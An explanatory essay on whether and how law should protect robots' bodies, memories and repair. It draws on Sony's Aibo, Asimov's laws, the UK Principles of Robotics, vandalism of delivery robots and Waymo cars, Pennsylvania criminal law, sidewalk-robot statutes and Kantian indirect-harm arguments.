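# Legal protection for the safety and survival of robots, and the priority of human safety

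## What protecting a robot by law would mean

Legal protection for robots would limit people's freedom to hit or wreck certain machines, wipe their memories or leave them without repair. Property law already does this in part, because a robot's owner has a legal claim against a stranger who breaks it. Some proposals go further and would punish an attack on a robot more heavily than damage to ordinary property, such as a bicycle. Others would require manufacturers to keep their robots working, or would give robots rights of their own. Each proposal also has to specify when a person's safety overrides the robot's.

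For the purposes of such a law, a robot is a physical machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them with some independence from a human operator. The operator is the person or company that runs the machine and is legally responsible for it. Sidewalk delivery robots and robotic dogs qualify, but a chatbot does not because it has no body.

The program that makes a robot autonomous need not run inside it. Anders Sandberg, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, complained in Robohub's *Law-abiding robots?* (2016) that a draft European Parliament report dealt mostly with robots, although their software could run in the cloud or in a remote jurisdiction. Sandberg was worried about liability, but the same problem applies to survival, because a law that protected only a robot's body would not protect its memory if that were stored on a company's server.

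### What a machine can lose

"Safety" and "survival" can mean at least four things for a machine: its body stays undamaged, it keeps operating, its software and memory persist, or someone repairs it when it breaks instead of scrapping it. When a person dies, body, activity and memory are lost together, so people seldom need separate words for them. A robot can lose one and keep the others, as Sony's robotic dog, the Aibo, shows.

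Sony first sold the Aibo, a robot dog, in 1999. It has cameras and sensors, and it stores its own name, its owner's face and the layout of its surroundings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sony's dog robot can't do chores but offers companionship* (2026). Sony builds every dog of the current model to the same design, apart from the colour, so they differ mostly in what they have stored. BuzzFeed News' *All Robot Dogs Go To The Cloud* describes how each dog's behaviour changes with the people around it.

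If a car crushed one of Sony's Aibo robot dogs, its memory could continue in another body, provided that Sony's backup service works as the company described. When Sony announced the current model in 2017, Android Police (2017) reported that the mandatory cloud subscription included backups, which an owner could move to a new unit if the old one was beyond repair. Sony's own announcement, which CDRinfo reprinted, called the transfer a planned future service.

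The reverse happens in Sony's adoption programme, which preserves the robot's body but not its data. Owners who can no longer keep an Aibo donate it, and Sony repairs and upgrades it before a hospital or care home takes it in. The Sony official who runs the programme told the Los Angeles Times that owners feel as though they are sending off their own child, but Sony deletes the data from the dog's life with them before it moves, as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Sony starts 'foster parent' program for Aibo* reports.

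Any owner can do the same thing at home. Sony's *Restoring aibo to the default state (Initialization)* explains how to return the dog to its condition on the day of delivery with a few taps in an app. Sony's *Transferring aibo* tells owners to do this before they give the dog away, since the next owner might otherwise see their personal data. So a human interest in privacy already overrides the robot's survival, in the sense of preserved memory, even when nobody's physical safety is at stake.

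Repair is a separate matter. Sony closed its robot division in 2006 and ended support for its old AIBO robot dogs in 2014, writes Norimatsu (2025) in *AIBOにみる「修理の心得」*, an essay on what the AIBO teaches about repair. The decision left the dogs' bodies and memories intact, but each dog's next serious fault would probably be its last. Owners felt that a pet they had thought immortal was now going to die. A group of engineers, many of them former Sony employees, took over the repairs at a company called A-Fun, which Norimatsu heads. His essay's subtitle lists what followed: body donation, funerals, donor transplants and the search for foster homes.

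Sony has been more careful with the current model. Gulf News' *Sony discontinues Japan sales of robot puppy 'aibo'* reports that the company ended sales in Japan in 2026 but promised to continue technical support, spare parts and the cloud plans that store the dogs' memories. One owner, a dentist who had lost four real dogs, told BuzzFeed News that she knew her Aibo was "not going to die", but that depends on Sony keeping the servers running and the parts in stock.

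A lawmaker has to specify which loss a statute forbids, but does not have to decide which of these dogs is "really" the same dog. A vandal who smashes an Aibo with a recent backup destroys an expensive object and possibly little else. Someone who resets an Aibo without the owner's consent leaves the machine undamaged but erases everything the owner recognised in it.

### Four kinds of protection

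The simplest legal tool is an offence of damaging robots, which requires only that everyone refrain from doing so. It does not presuppose that a robot can be wronged, just as a ban on defacing monuments does not presuppose that a statue can be. A legislature could also extend the offence to owners, who are generally free under property law to destroy their own machines.

A *duty to maintain* requires a robot's owner or maker to spend money on it. A law against damaging robots would not have applied to Sony when it stopped repairing its Aibo robot dogs in 2014, because Sony didn't damage them. Only a duty to supply parts, updates or server access would address abandonment, and the law would have to specify how many years that duty lasts.

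A *right held by the robot* would be a larger legal change. Sandberg explains in his Robohub article that the law currently divides the world into subjects, which can hold rights and duties, and objects, which cannot. Companies are subjects and pets are objects, though he notes that the law treats animals as something in between. To hold a right, a robot would have to become at least partly a subject, which raises the question of legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties in law.

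In *Do robots need rights?*, which discusses the film *Chappie*, the law lecturer Luke Moffett separates laws that would restrain robots from laws that would protect them. He thinks conscious robots would need "some basic rights of existence". In practice, a right differs from an offence in who can complain and who can consent. An owner can forgive damage to his property, but he could not waive a right that belonged to the robot, and somebody would have to go to court on its behalf.

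Another form of protection is a *permission for the robot to defend itself*. It would lift a prohibition without placing a new duty on anyone, so that a machine could push back, or do worse, when someone attacked it. Because an engineer has to build in that response, the permission in effect goes to the maker and the operator, while anyone nearby bears the risk. Of the four protections, this one conflicts most directly with human safety.

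### Asimov's Third Law

The best-known rule about a robot's survival comes from fiction. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* entry traces the first formal statement of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws to his story "Runaround", in the March 1942 issue of the magazine *Astounding*. In paraphrase:

1. A robot must not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless obedience would break the First Law.
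3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so would break the First or the Second Law.

The plot of "Runaround" depends on how the laws are ranked. In Robohub's summary, a robot named Speedy gets stuck between an order to fetch selenium and the danger of fetching it. The men in charge break the deadlock by putting themselves in harm's way and telling Speedy that they will die without the selenium. Speedy then goes to fetch it, because human safety outranks both of the other laws.

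The Third Law requires a robot to protect itself but puts no duty on anyone else, so it is not the early charter for robots that people sometimes take it for. A man who takes a hammer to Speedy breaks none of the three laws. He could even order Speedy into a furnace, and Speedy would have to go, because obedience outranks self-preservation. The Third Law guards against accident and waste, when a machine would be lost though no human needs or wants to lose it.

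In a remark that *A Question of Responsibility* reprints, Asimov insisted that his robots were "machines designed by engineers", with the laws as their built-in safeguards. He later offered a version of the laws for ordinary tools. Under its Third Law, a tool should stay intact in use unless its job or someone's safety requires its destruction. Such a rule benefits the tool's owner.

The European Parliament draft that Sandberg discussed treated Asimov's laws as instructions to designers, producers and operators, on the grounds that nobody can convert them into machine code. On his reading, humans must make sure that robots avoid "breaking expensive things, like themselves". Other writers have since rewritten the Third Law for real machines. But even when addressed to humans, Asimov's version covers what the robot does to itself and not what a passer-by does to it, which is the usual reason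 for wanting a protection law.

### The UK Principles of Robotics

A British group was also dissatisfied with Asimov's laws but took the opposite approach. In September 2010 two UK research councils, for engineering and physical sciences (the EPSRC) and for arts and humanities, brought together people from technology, industry, law, the arts and social science. The group's rules appeared online in 2011 and were formally published in *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016). The group objected chiefly that Asimov addressed robots as if they were people, when any law must apply to the humans who design and use robots.

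"Principles of robotics" sets out five rules. Nobody should design robots as weapons, except for national security. Robots should comply with existing law, including privacy law, and the responsible agents are always human. Robots are products, and their makers should design them to be safe and secure. Makers should not use the illusion of emotions to exploit vulnerable users. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

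The rule on products is the counterpart of Asimov's Third Law, but it is meant to protect people. It calls for design processes that assure robots' "safety and security", which could be misread as a promise of the robots' survival. The commentary clarifies the meaning with examples of household appliances and children's toys that are safe to buy and use. Bryson (2016), one of the drafters, writes in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that Asimov's last law concerns self-protection, "but robots have no selves", so the group instead wrote a rule to protect humans from badly made robots.

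Boden and colleagues rank human safety above the safety of machines only in the commentary, as an aside. They write that owners may well want to protect their robots, just as people fit alarms to houses and cars, "but we will always value human safety over that of machines." They give no argument for this, perhaps because they expected no one to disagree.

The sentence ranks human safety above robot safety, so it doesn't apply when no person's safety is at stake, as when a teenager kicks a delivery robot for fun or a company shuts down a server to save money. Someone can fully accept this ranking and still support a severe law against robot abuse, meaning deliberately hitting, damaging, obstructing or degrading a robot. The sentence also doesn't specify how likely or serious a danger to a person must be before someone may wreck a valuable machine. Boddington (2016) argues more broadly in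 *EPSRC principles of robotics*, a commentary on the rules, that their notion of safety "needs elaboration and specification" and that safety is only a minimum ethical goal.

The group was firm that no robot should ever be "armed" to protect itself, for instance with built-in taser shocks. An earlier draft had allowed manufacturers and owners to build "self defence" capabilities into a robot, but the members deleted the phrase. They acknowledged that their position went further than existing law, under which the question would be whether the owner had committed something like an assault without reasonable excuse.

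In the commentary on exploiting users, the drafters feared that once a user had grown attached to a robot toy, a manufacturer could claim that the toy had needs and charge the family for them. They did not apply this concern to maintenance, but a duty on owners to maintain their robots could give manufacturers the same opportunity, backed by law.

Bryson would rather prevent the problem, and holds that people are obliged to build machines to which they owe nothing, such as ones with "backed-up minds, mass-produced bodies". The current Aibo comes close to that description, at least on paper. An essay in The Conversation on Asimov's laws similarly argues that an army that sacrifices its robots probably does them no wrong, because they "have no lives to lose". If both are right, destroying a robot does not wrong the robot, though it may still harm someone else.

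### The reasons, and the order of decisions

Advocates give three reasons for protecting robots by law. First, cruelty to lifelike robots may harm the people who commit or watch it. The researcher Kate Darling bases her proposal to protect social robots on this concern. Second, a robot might have interests of its own, in which case harming it would wrong it. Third, people depend on the work some robots do, such as carrying medicine or searching rubble.

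These reasons apply to different sets of robots. A law meant to prevent cruelty would protect robots that look alive, whether or not they are useful, and would be based on what an onlooker sees happen to the body. A law based on robots' own interests would protect only robots that have interests, whatever they look like, and might protect their memory more than their casing. If robots were protected for their usefulness, a pipe-inspection robot would qualify regardless of its appearance, but only until a better model was available.

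For that reason it matters in which order a lawmaker takes the decisions:

1. Find out what existing law already forbids, and what it leaves out.
2. Choose the reason for going further, because the reason fixes which robots the law covers.
3. Pick the loss to prevent (damage, shutdown, erasure or scrapping) and the kind of protection that fits it.
4. Say when a person may stop, damage or destroy a robot in spite of that protection.
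5. Say what the robot itself may do when someone attacks it.
6. Decide how long someone must keep it working, and at whose expense.
7. Try the draft on awkward cases.

Sony's robot dog, the Aibo, is one such case. If "destroying a robot" means breaking its body, a stranger who wipes an Aibo's memory out of spite commits no offence under the draft. If it also covers erasing the memory, Sony commits an offence each time it wipes a dog for its adoption programme, and so does every owner who resets one by following Sony's privacy instructions.

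## How robots are damaged now, and what existing law does about it

Lawmakers considering a new offence need to know what people do to robots and which of those acts are already illegal. Most recent American reports of damage involve sidewalk delivery robots, small wheeled machines that carry restaurant meals to customers. They travel unattended in public and cannot right themselves if someone tips them over.

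### Attacks on delivery robots

The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026), which carries a New York Times report, describes attacks on robots in three US cities within about a year. In Miami, a man tried to throw a delivery robot off a bridge. In Los Angeles, a crowd surrounded one and beat it. In Sacramento, three men filmed themselves toppling a robot and slamming it on the pavement, and their video, captioned "Protecting the world from AI", drew nearly 2.5 million views.

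People treated delivery robots similarly several years earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *Crowbar attacks, kid mischief, dog pee* (2022) reported that angry pedestrians had kicked them and pranksters had boxed them in with barricades. When a group of robots got stuck behind discarded scooters on the UCLA campus, some students took pity and cleared a path. Others asked why nobody broke the robots and stole the food.

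People can start mistreating robots soon after they arrive in a new city. Uber Eats began robot deliveries in Philadelphia in March 2026, using machines from Avride. Within three weeks, people had sat on the robots, written on them and kicked one over, according to the local news site Billy Penn. One robot drove around with "DESTROY ME PLZ" scrawled on it.

An Uber Eats delivery robot was kicked twice in Center City Philadelphia around midnight on the robots' eighteenth day in the city, and the second kick toppled it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphians are messing with Uber Eats delivery robots* (2026). Security cameras on a passing karaoke trolley filmed the incident. Chebanenko (2026), in *Uber Eats delivery robot gets kicked in Center City Philadelphia*, adds that the two people responsible eventually set the robot back on its wheels.

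Cuffe (2026) reported in *Philly delivery robots expand to Grubhub and Wonder* that, despite the hostility, the robots were expanding to two more delivery services by October.

People who follow the attacks disagree about the motive. Eunisses Hernandez, a Los Angeles city council member with many robots in her district, told The New York Times that residents feel left behind, and that a delivery robot is the closest most of them get, outside the internet, to AI and the corporations behind it. Donald Hantula, a psychologist at Temple University in Philadelphia, told Billy Penn that a city has a baseline amount of vandalism whatever the target, and that the robots are "the new cool thing on the block". He thinks that without them, the same people would be spraying bus stops and street signs.

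If Hantula is right, a special offence of attacking robots would mostly relabel vandalism that is already illegal. If Hernandez is right, some attackers are making a political point, and a heavier penalty for damaging robots than for damaging bus stops would look to them like the state siding with the companies.

### hitchBOT and the burned Waymo cars

Philadelphians compared each of the 2026 incidents to the destruction of hitchBOT, a Canadian robot that travelled by hitchhiking. Its journeys tested how generous strangers would be to a machine. It had crossed Canada, Germany and the Netherlands before its trip through the United States began in 2015. Somebody decapitated it in Philadelphia near Elfreth's Alley, a historic street. The alley's museum held a "Remembering hitchBOT" event ten years later.

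The destruction of one robot gave Philadelphia a reputation for attacking robots. Hantula and his former doctoral student Lindsay Ouellette, who studies robot abuse, told Billy Penn that the reputation is undeserved because people attack robots all over the country, though Hantula conceded that "the perverse pride is a Philly thing".

Attacks on robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers, can do far more damage. In February 2024, people celebrating Chinese New Year in San Francisco set fire to a car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Insurance Journal's *California Lawmakers Call for Stricter Regulation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a Reuters report, called it the most destructive attack on driverless vehicles in the United States up to then. In June 2025, people burned several more Waymo cars in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids.

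A Waymo car had hit a cyclist the week before the San Francisco fire, and the previous October a robotaxi from Waymo's rival Cruise had struck a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet. Reuters linked the arson to public anger over these accidents, although nobody has shown that the people who lit the fire were motivated by them. A burning car endangers people nearby, so prosecutors can bring arson charges that would not fit someone who topples a food delivery robot.

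### Why nobody knows the rate

Roughly 5,000 delivery robots work in the United States, mostly without incident, according to Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment bank Yorkville Ives. He expects the number to reach 8,000 within three years. No one has published the number of attacks on these robots, so the rate of attacks can't be calculated. The published reports are compatible with 50 attacks a year, which would be about one for every hundred robots, or with 5,000, which would average one per robot.

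Police have few recorded cases of damage to robots and make few arrests. Jasmine Reilly, a spokesperson for the Philadelphia police, told The New York Times that a robot cannot call the authorities, and that "unless people report it, we won't know anything about it."

The operators know much more, because several of them employ people who watch the robots remotely and help them when they have trouble. But Ali Kashani, chief executive of the delivery robot company Serve Robotics, said his company calls the police only very rarely. "We actually don't want to be using police resources for this," he told the paper. Kashani also said that vandalism and public acceptance were among his main concerns when Serve designed its robots. The company may therefore also have a commercial reason to avoid prosecuting a city's residents, since it depends on their goodwill.

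Records of what robots do to people are no better. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026), 25-year-old Li Gordon-Washington describes how an Uber robot ran into her from behind at a street corner. She reflexively kicked it. When she tried to report the collision, nobody seemed to know which government agency, if any, logged such complaints. She would appear as an attacker in a tally of kicks and as a victim in a tally of collisions.

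Online videos are a poor substitute for either tally. People film the spectacular attacks and post the ones they expect others to enjoy, so a clip's view count reflects what audiences like rather than how often such attacks happen. The videos also don't show that attacks per robot are increasing, because there are more robots on the streets and more people filming them. One Philadelphian joked to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that "you'd have to assume that two of these things a year" would end up in the river, and official records contain little data to check that number against.

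### What would make someone kick a robot

Ouellette tried to find out by experiment. She completed a doctorate in social psychology at Temple in 2025 with a dissertation whose main title is "From Fiction to Friction" (Temple Now, 2026). She compared two motives for kicking a delivery robot. In what psychologists call moral violence, the attacker thinks the target deserves it, for instance because the robot is malfunctioning or in the way. In instrumental violence, the attacker kicks the robot to gain something, which was $100 in her experiments.

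In Ouellette's survey of college students, one in five said they would consider aggression against a delivery robot when offered $100, according to The Business Times. She found that the money was a stronger motive than a malfunctioning robot, which she had expected to provoke more aggression.

That figure is limited evidence of what people would do, because the article gives neither the number of students nor the full wording of the question, and students who would "consider" kicking a robot might not do it. Imagining kicking a robot for $100 carries no risk, whereas someone on a real street might face a crowd, a camera or a bill for $10,000. Passers-by aren't offered money to kick robots, and the closest real reward is probably attention online, which Ouellette names as a motive for abuse.

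Ouellette also found that people were about as willing to harm a robot with humanlike features as one without them. This bears on design choices such as the animated eyes that blink and wink on Avride's robots and the human names Serve gives its own. Billy Penn reports that she also talked with the people who had kicked robots, and that they often made the harm seem normal through dehumanization, the habit of seeing someone as less than human. Hantula advises the companies to let the robots be "rectangles on wheels".

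### Criminal damage

Deliberately breaking someone else's robot is already a crime almost everywhere, under the same laws that protect other property. The prosecutor has to prove that the robot belonged to someone else and that the accused damaged it on purpose or, in many places, recklessly.

In Pennsylvania, the offence is called criminal mischief. After the incidents of March 2026, Philadelphia police told The Philadelphia Inquirer that vandals could face that charge or a lesser code violation, depending on "the severity of the damage and the circumstances of the encounter." They were not investigating the sitting or the kicking.

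The state's criminal code grades the offence by the owner's financial loss. A loss above $5,000 makes it a felony, while the smallest losses make it a summary offence, the lowest grade. Avride's robots cost about $10,000 each, so a person who wrecked one could face a felony charge, and a person who scuffed one would face something closer to a fine. The same grading would apply to damage to other property, such as an expensive bicycle.

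Grading damage by price works well for delivery robots, which are interchangeable commercial equipment, but less well for a robot that somebody has lived with. An old Aibo, Sony's robot dog, might sell for little second-hand even though its owner would pay a great deal to get it back, and the grade cannot reflect that difference.

A second difficulty concerns memory. Whether resetting a stranger's Aibo robot dog counts as damage depends on how the legislature has defined the word. Under England's Criminal Damage Act 1971, as amended, changing a computer's contents is not criminal damage unless it impairs the machine's physical condition. A prosecutor would have to charge a malicious reset under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 instead, which covers unauthorised interference with programs and data and requires proof of different elements from criminal damage.

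Proving who damaged a robot may be harder than proving that a crime took place, because an attacker can kick it and walk away within seconds. Delivery robots carry cameras, and some companies have given footage to the police. This helps to identify vandals, but it also feeds the suspicion that makes some people dislike the robots. One passer-by in Philadelphia called them "police surveillance bots", although The Philadelphia Inquirer found no proof that the city's robots work with the local police.

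### Compensation and theft

An owner can also sue. Courts generally award the cost of repair, or the robot's value if it is beyond repair, and sometimes the income the owner lost while it could not be used. Late in 2025 the Austin company Social Robotics sued the online streamer IShowSpeed for damaging its robot, Rizzbot, during a livestream.

The attack on Rizzbot was better suited to a lawsuit than most, because the defendant was famous, presumably had money, and had broadcast the evidence himself. When an unknown person kicks a robot, the operator first has to identify them, and a lawyer may cost more than the repair. The claim also belongs entirely to the owner, so if Social Robotics dropped its case, nobody could continue it on Rizzbot's behalf.

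A person who carries off a delivery robot intending to keep or sell it steals it from the operator. A person who forces the lid open and takes the food inside steals from the restaurant or the customer, and may also damage the operator's robot. Theft requires an intention to deprive the owner of the property, usually permanently. Someone who turns a robot around, or sits on it as a joke during a delivery, does not commit theft because they have not taken anything.

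### Robots as pedestrians

Many American states have statutes on delivery robots, which most of the statutes call personal delivery devices. Their main purpose is to let the robots use sidewalks. Virginia passed the first in 2017. Queen Mary University of London keeps a list of legislation on machines that includes delivery robot laws from eleven states and the District of Columbia, but it omits New Hampshire's.

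Some state laws treat delivery robots as pedestrians. Under Pennsylvania's 2020 law, a delivery robot "shall be regulated as a pedestrian and shall not be deemed a vehicle", as quoted in FindLaw's *Should Sidewalk Robots Have Legal Rights as Pedestrians?* New Hampshire gives a robot "all the rights and duties applicable to a pedestrian" while it is on the sidewalk or crossing the road, according to the statute text in the New Hampshire General Court's *Personal Delivery Devices and Mobile Carriers*.

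Both states rank robots below human pedestrians. New Hampshire's robots must yield to people on sidewalks and crosswalks, and must not "unreasonably interfere with pedestrians or traffic". Pennsylvania's must also yield to cyclists. Drivers, however, must stop for a robot on a crosswalk as they would for a person.

Laws that classify robots as pedestrians do not protect them as legal persons, at least in any sense that would help a robot under attack, though FindLaw wondered whether such laws were starting to give robots "something like legal personhood". The laws permit a robot to be on the sidewalk and cross the road, and its operator holds those permissions. Someone who knocks down a robot commits criminal mischief, not the assault he would commit by knocking down a human pedestrian. FindLaw itself explains that calling the robot a pedestrian was the easiest way to regulate a moving box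 that shares space with people.

The remaining rules protect people from the robots. New Hampshire limits them to 10 miles per hour on sidewalks and requires a human operator to monitor or control them. Each robot must have brakes and a plate showing a unique number and the operator's contact details. The owner needs at least $100,000 of liability insurance. In Pennsylvania, an operator who breaks the rules can be fined $25 to $1,000, according to Infobae's *Bloquear robots que hacen domicilios puede llevarte a la cárcel* (2026), which cites The Philadelphia Inquirer.

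Pennsylvania sets looser limits. When its law passed, Pittsburgh City Paper reported that it allows robots of up to 550 pounds and sidewalk speeds of up to 12 miles per hour, three or four times walking pace. Washington State's weight limit is 120 pounds. Eric Boerer of the advocacy group Bike Pittsburgh objected that some of the machines could be the size of a refrigerator on a narrow sidewalk. The robots now in Philadelphia have a top speed of only about 5 miles per hour.

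The politics of these laws help explain public anger at the robots. Amazon and FedEx lobbied for the laws in more than a dozen states. In Pennsylvania, most Republicans supported the bill and most Democrats opposed it, as did labour unions and accessibility groups. It became law without the governor's signature, and it gives cities no clear way to write their own rules. New Hampshire expressly forbids local authorities to ban the robots, though they may impose reasonable restrictions. Residents who dislike the robots therefore have little to gain from complaining to their city government.

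South Korea reached a similar arrangement through national legislation. Robots could not use Korean sidewalks until 17 November 2023, when a revised law on intelligent robots took effect and gave outdoor robots the status of pedestrians, according to The Korea Times' *Robots slowly integrating into everyday life in Korea*. The robots must obey the Road Traffic Act, and insurance is compulsory. If a robot jaywalks, its operator pays a fine of 30,000 won, about $23.

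Korea allows heavier sidewalk robots than Pennsylvania but sets lower speed limits. A Korean robot may weigh up to 500 kilograms, twice Pennsylvania's limit of about 250, and be up to 80 centimetres wide. Its maximum speed is between 5 and 15 kilometres per hour, depending on its weight, while Pennsylvania's limit is about 19 kilometres per hour at any weight. The Korean rule fits the danger more closely, because a heavier robot does more harm in a collision at the same speed. As in the American statutes, the duties that The Korea Times describes fall on robots and their operators. Someone who kicks a delivery robot in Korea would be liable under the general law.

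### The special case of drones

Flying robots already have stronger legal protection than those on the ground. US federal law makes it a crime to wilfully damage or destroy an aircraft, punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The criminal code defines an aircraft as a contrivance invented, used or designed to fly, and doesn't require anyone to be on board. A person who shoots down a delivery drone can therefore face a far heavier charge than one who destroys a more expensive robot on the sidewalk.

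Congress wrote the offence with passenger planes in mind, and it covers drones because its definition of aircraft is broad. Still, it makes some sense to punish damage to a drone more heavily than damage to a food delivery robot, because a falling drone can injure people below, while a toppled delivery robot seldom hurts anyone. The heavier penalty serves to protect people in the air and on the ground, and protects drones only incidentally.

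New Hampshire's delivery device statute contains no comparable offence for sidewalk robots and only regulates how they operate. Police in Philadelphia mentioned only ordinary vandalism charges. FindLaw's article ends by presenting as alarming a future in which kicking a delivery robot would count as assault.

### The arrest of Carolyn Marvin

The best-known police action over a delivery robot in 2026 involved no damage. Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor of communication at the University of Pennsylvania, had made a habit of standing in front of Uber Eats robots when she met them in the street. The police intervened for the first time on 14 October, according to Sottile's CNN article *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (2026).

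Marvin was on her way home from a flu shot when she saw a robot on Filbert Street and stopped in front of it. Officers responded to a report of "criminal mischief involving a robot" at about 1:16 p.m., according to *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months* (Hunt, 2026), an article on the local site PhillyVoice. They told her several times to move, and she refused. They handcuffed her, put her in a police car and cited her for disorderly conduct.

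Marvin objects that the robots take delivery workers' jobs, endanger people on the sidewalk and carry cameras. She usually blocks a robot for 10 or 15 minutes, moving when it moves, so she says the worst result is a late lunch for an office worker. She said she never considered that she might be arrested. "I wasn't impeding any persons. I was impeding a machine," she told CNN, in a report carried by HeadTopics as *The Arrested Woman Who Won't Let The Robots Pass*.

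Marvin also told CNN that she had been "under the impression that I had more rights than the robot did." She was right in one respect. John Mattiacci, a Philadelphia injury lawyer, confirmed to CNN that delivery robots must yield to other pedestrians, so the robot had to wait or go around her. But that rule does not entitle a person to pin a robot in place. The police accused her of a general public-order offence rather than of breaking any rule about robots.

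Her conduct does not fit the offence of disorderly conduct well. Pennsylvania's criminal code defines it as fighting, making unreasonable noise, using obscenity, or creating a hazardous or physically offensive condition for no legitimate purpose. The person must also intend to cause public inconvenience, annoyance or alarm, or recklessly risk causing it. If the citation rests on that definition, a court would have to decide whether she created a hazard by standing still in front of a food robot, and whether protest is a legitimate purpose. Internazionale's *La donna che vuole fermare i robot per le consegne a domicilio* (2026) reports that the police cited her for interrupting a business activity, which the definition does not list.

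Marvin plans to contest the citation on free-speech grounds under the First Amendment. She once taught a university course on freedom of expression, and she argues that she may protest against corporations in the same public space that their robots occupy. Sidewalks are the classic place for protest in American law, and she says she always leaves room for people to pass. Blocking a robot starts the conversations she wants to have with strangers.

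The city could reasonably reply that American courts let governments restrict the time, place and manner of a protest, as long as the restriction is not based on the message and leaves other ways to express it. Marvin could have made the same case by standing beside the robot with a placard. Although she physically blocked only a machine, she was also holding up a company's delivery to a waiting customer. The police might well have told her to stop if she had stood in front of a human courier and stepped sideways whenever he did.

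No court had ruled on any of this by the end of November 2026, when Marvin told Internazionale that she was still waiting for a hearing date. She has continued to block robots. She thinks the officers hesitated for so long because they were not sure they could arrest her.

Philadelphia police more likely handled the two cases differently for practical reasons than because the city punishes people for obstructing robots but not for kicking them over. Someone called the police about Marvin while she was still there, and she then refused a direct order in front of a crowd. The people who kicked over the robot in March had gone, and the police did not investigate that attack.

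### What existing law leaves out

Criminal damage and theft both require that the property belong to someone else. Avride could crush all its Philadelphia robots without committing either offence, provided that no lender or partner had a stake in them. An owner who livestreamed himself beating his robot dog to pieces would also be within his property rights, as long as he endangered nobody. Whether this is a gap in the law depends on the law's purpose. People who want to protect investment in delivery robots would have no reason to object to what the owner did, but people who think that cruelty to lifelike machines harms those who watch it would object whether or not he owned the robot.

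The gap in existing law that operators are most likely to notice is obstruction without damage. In March a pedestrian sat on an Uber Eats robot during a delivery, and in earlier years pranksters fenced robots in with barricades. Such acts can leave the robot unharmed and deprive its owner of nothing but time. In Marvin's case, the police filled the gap with a public-order charge that may be dismissed at a hearing.

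A new offence of obstructing a robot would be easy to draft badly. During an earlier trial of delivery robots at the University of Pittsburgh, a student in a wheelchair complained that one had stopped at a curb cut, the ramp from the road to the sidewalk, and trapped her in the street. Pittsburgh City Paper reports that the company, Starship, paused the trial and later resumed it. The student and the robot were in each other's way, so a carelessly worded statute could have made her the offender. The offence would need to cover only deliberate attempts to stop a robot, and it would still have to allow for protest.

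A new offence cannot solve the problem of unreported attacks, because often the attacker is the only person present and the only record is the operator's own camera footage. New Hampshire requires robots to carry a plate with the operator's name, so that anyone hit by a robot can find out whom to complain to, but its statute does not require operators to report collisions or attacks on their robots. A reporting duty would cost operators little, since many already monitor their robots remotely, and a single log could record both attacks on robots and the injuries and blocked ramps that robots cause. Without such reports, a legislature that made attacking robots an offence could not tell a few years later whether attacks had become rarer.

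## Protecting robots because cruelty to them may harm people

Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, has made the best-known argument for stopping an owner from beating his robot dog to pieces on a livestream. Her concern is for the owner and the people watching, and she doesn't claim that the robot suffers.

In *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, Darling (2012) explored whether the emotions people project onto robotic companions could lead to limited legal protection for these robots, similar to animal abuse laws. She presented the paper at a conference in Miami in April 2012 and published it in the book *Robot Law* in 2016. She defines social robots as machines that interact with people on a social level, such as Pleo, a toy baby dinosaur that whimpers when someone dangles it by the tail, and PARO, a robotic seal that keeps dementia patients company.

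Hers is an indirect-harm argument, which means that it would restrict cruelty to robots because the cruelty harms people. It has three premises:

1. People respond to lifelike robots as if they were alive, even when they know that they are machines.
2. Cruelty to such robots may therefore harm people, either by making those who commit or watch it harsher towards living beings, or by distressing onlookers.
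3. A law against this cruelty could prevent some of the harm, as animal cruelty laws are meant to do.

If all three are true, a legislature has a reason to protect some robots even if the robots' own interests don't matter morally. The argument also puts human safety first, because a protection that exists for people's sake gives no reason to let a person be harmed to save a robot.

### Kant's dog and Levy's children

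The idea that cruelty coarsens people comes from Immanuel Kant. He imagined a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work. Kant thought the man breaks no duty to the dog but damages his own humanity, since "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men."

In *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, Tobias Flattery, a philosopher at Wake Forest University, writes that Kant believed people have direct duties only to beings that can govern themselves by reason. Animals feel pain but lack that ability, so in Kant's view the duty to be kind to them is really a duty to other people. Darling applies the same reasoning to robotic companions.

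Flattery's version of the argument for robots starts from the prediction that people who regularly mistreat robots that look and behave like feeling creatures become more likely to mistreat humans. People ought to avoid doing things that have this effect, so they ought to avoid mistreating such robots. Because the prediction is about habits, it doesn't imply that a student who kicks a robot once will treat his flatmates any worse.

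David Levy, who writes about artificial intelligence, made a similar argument about children in 2009. He worried that they would copy how adults treat machines that resemble people. If children see their parents scream at a robot or hit it, he wrote, they may come to believe that it is acceptable to treat human beings that way. He rejected the comparison with animal rights, because animals can suffer and robots can't. Sweeney (2022), in *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights*, quotes the passage about parents and argues against it.

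Kant's and Levy's arguments call for different laws. On Kant's view, a man who tortures a robot alone in his garage damages himself, whereas on Levy's view the torture does harm only if someone sees it, most likely a child at home.

Darling has also given a reason to protect robots that does not depend on anyone becoming crueller. In a talk described in Smithsonian Magazine's *Should Robots Have Rights?*, she argued that although people say they protect animals because animals feel pain, they also do it because they bond with animals. They see an attack on an animal as an attack on the people who value it. If so, a robot that somebody loves might deserve similar protection.

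### Do people respond to robots as if they were alive?

The hosts of the podcast Radiolab asked six children, aged about seven or eight, to hold a Barbie doll, a live hamster and a Furby upside down. A Furby is an owl-like toy that plays the words "Me scared!" when someone turns it over. Darling (2021), in *Could You Kill a Robot Dinosaur?*, reports that the children held the doll for about five minutes, until their arms got tired, and the hamster for an average of eight seconds. They put the Furby down after about a minute, and one child said of it, "I didn't want him to be scared."

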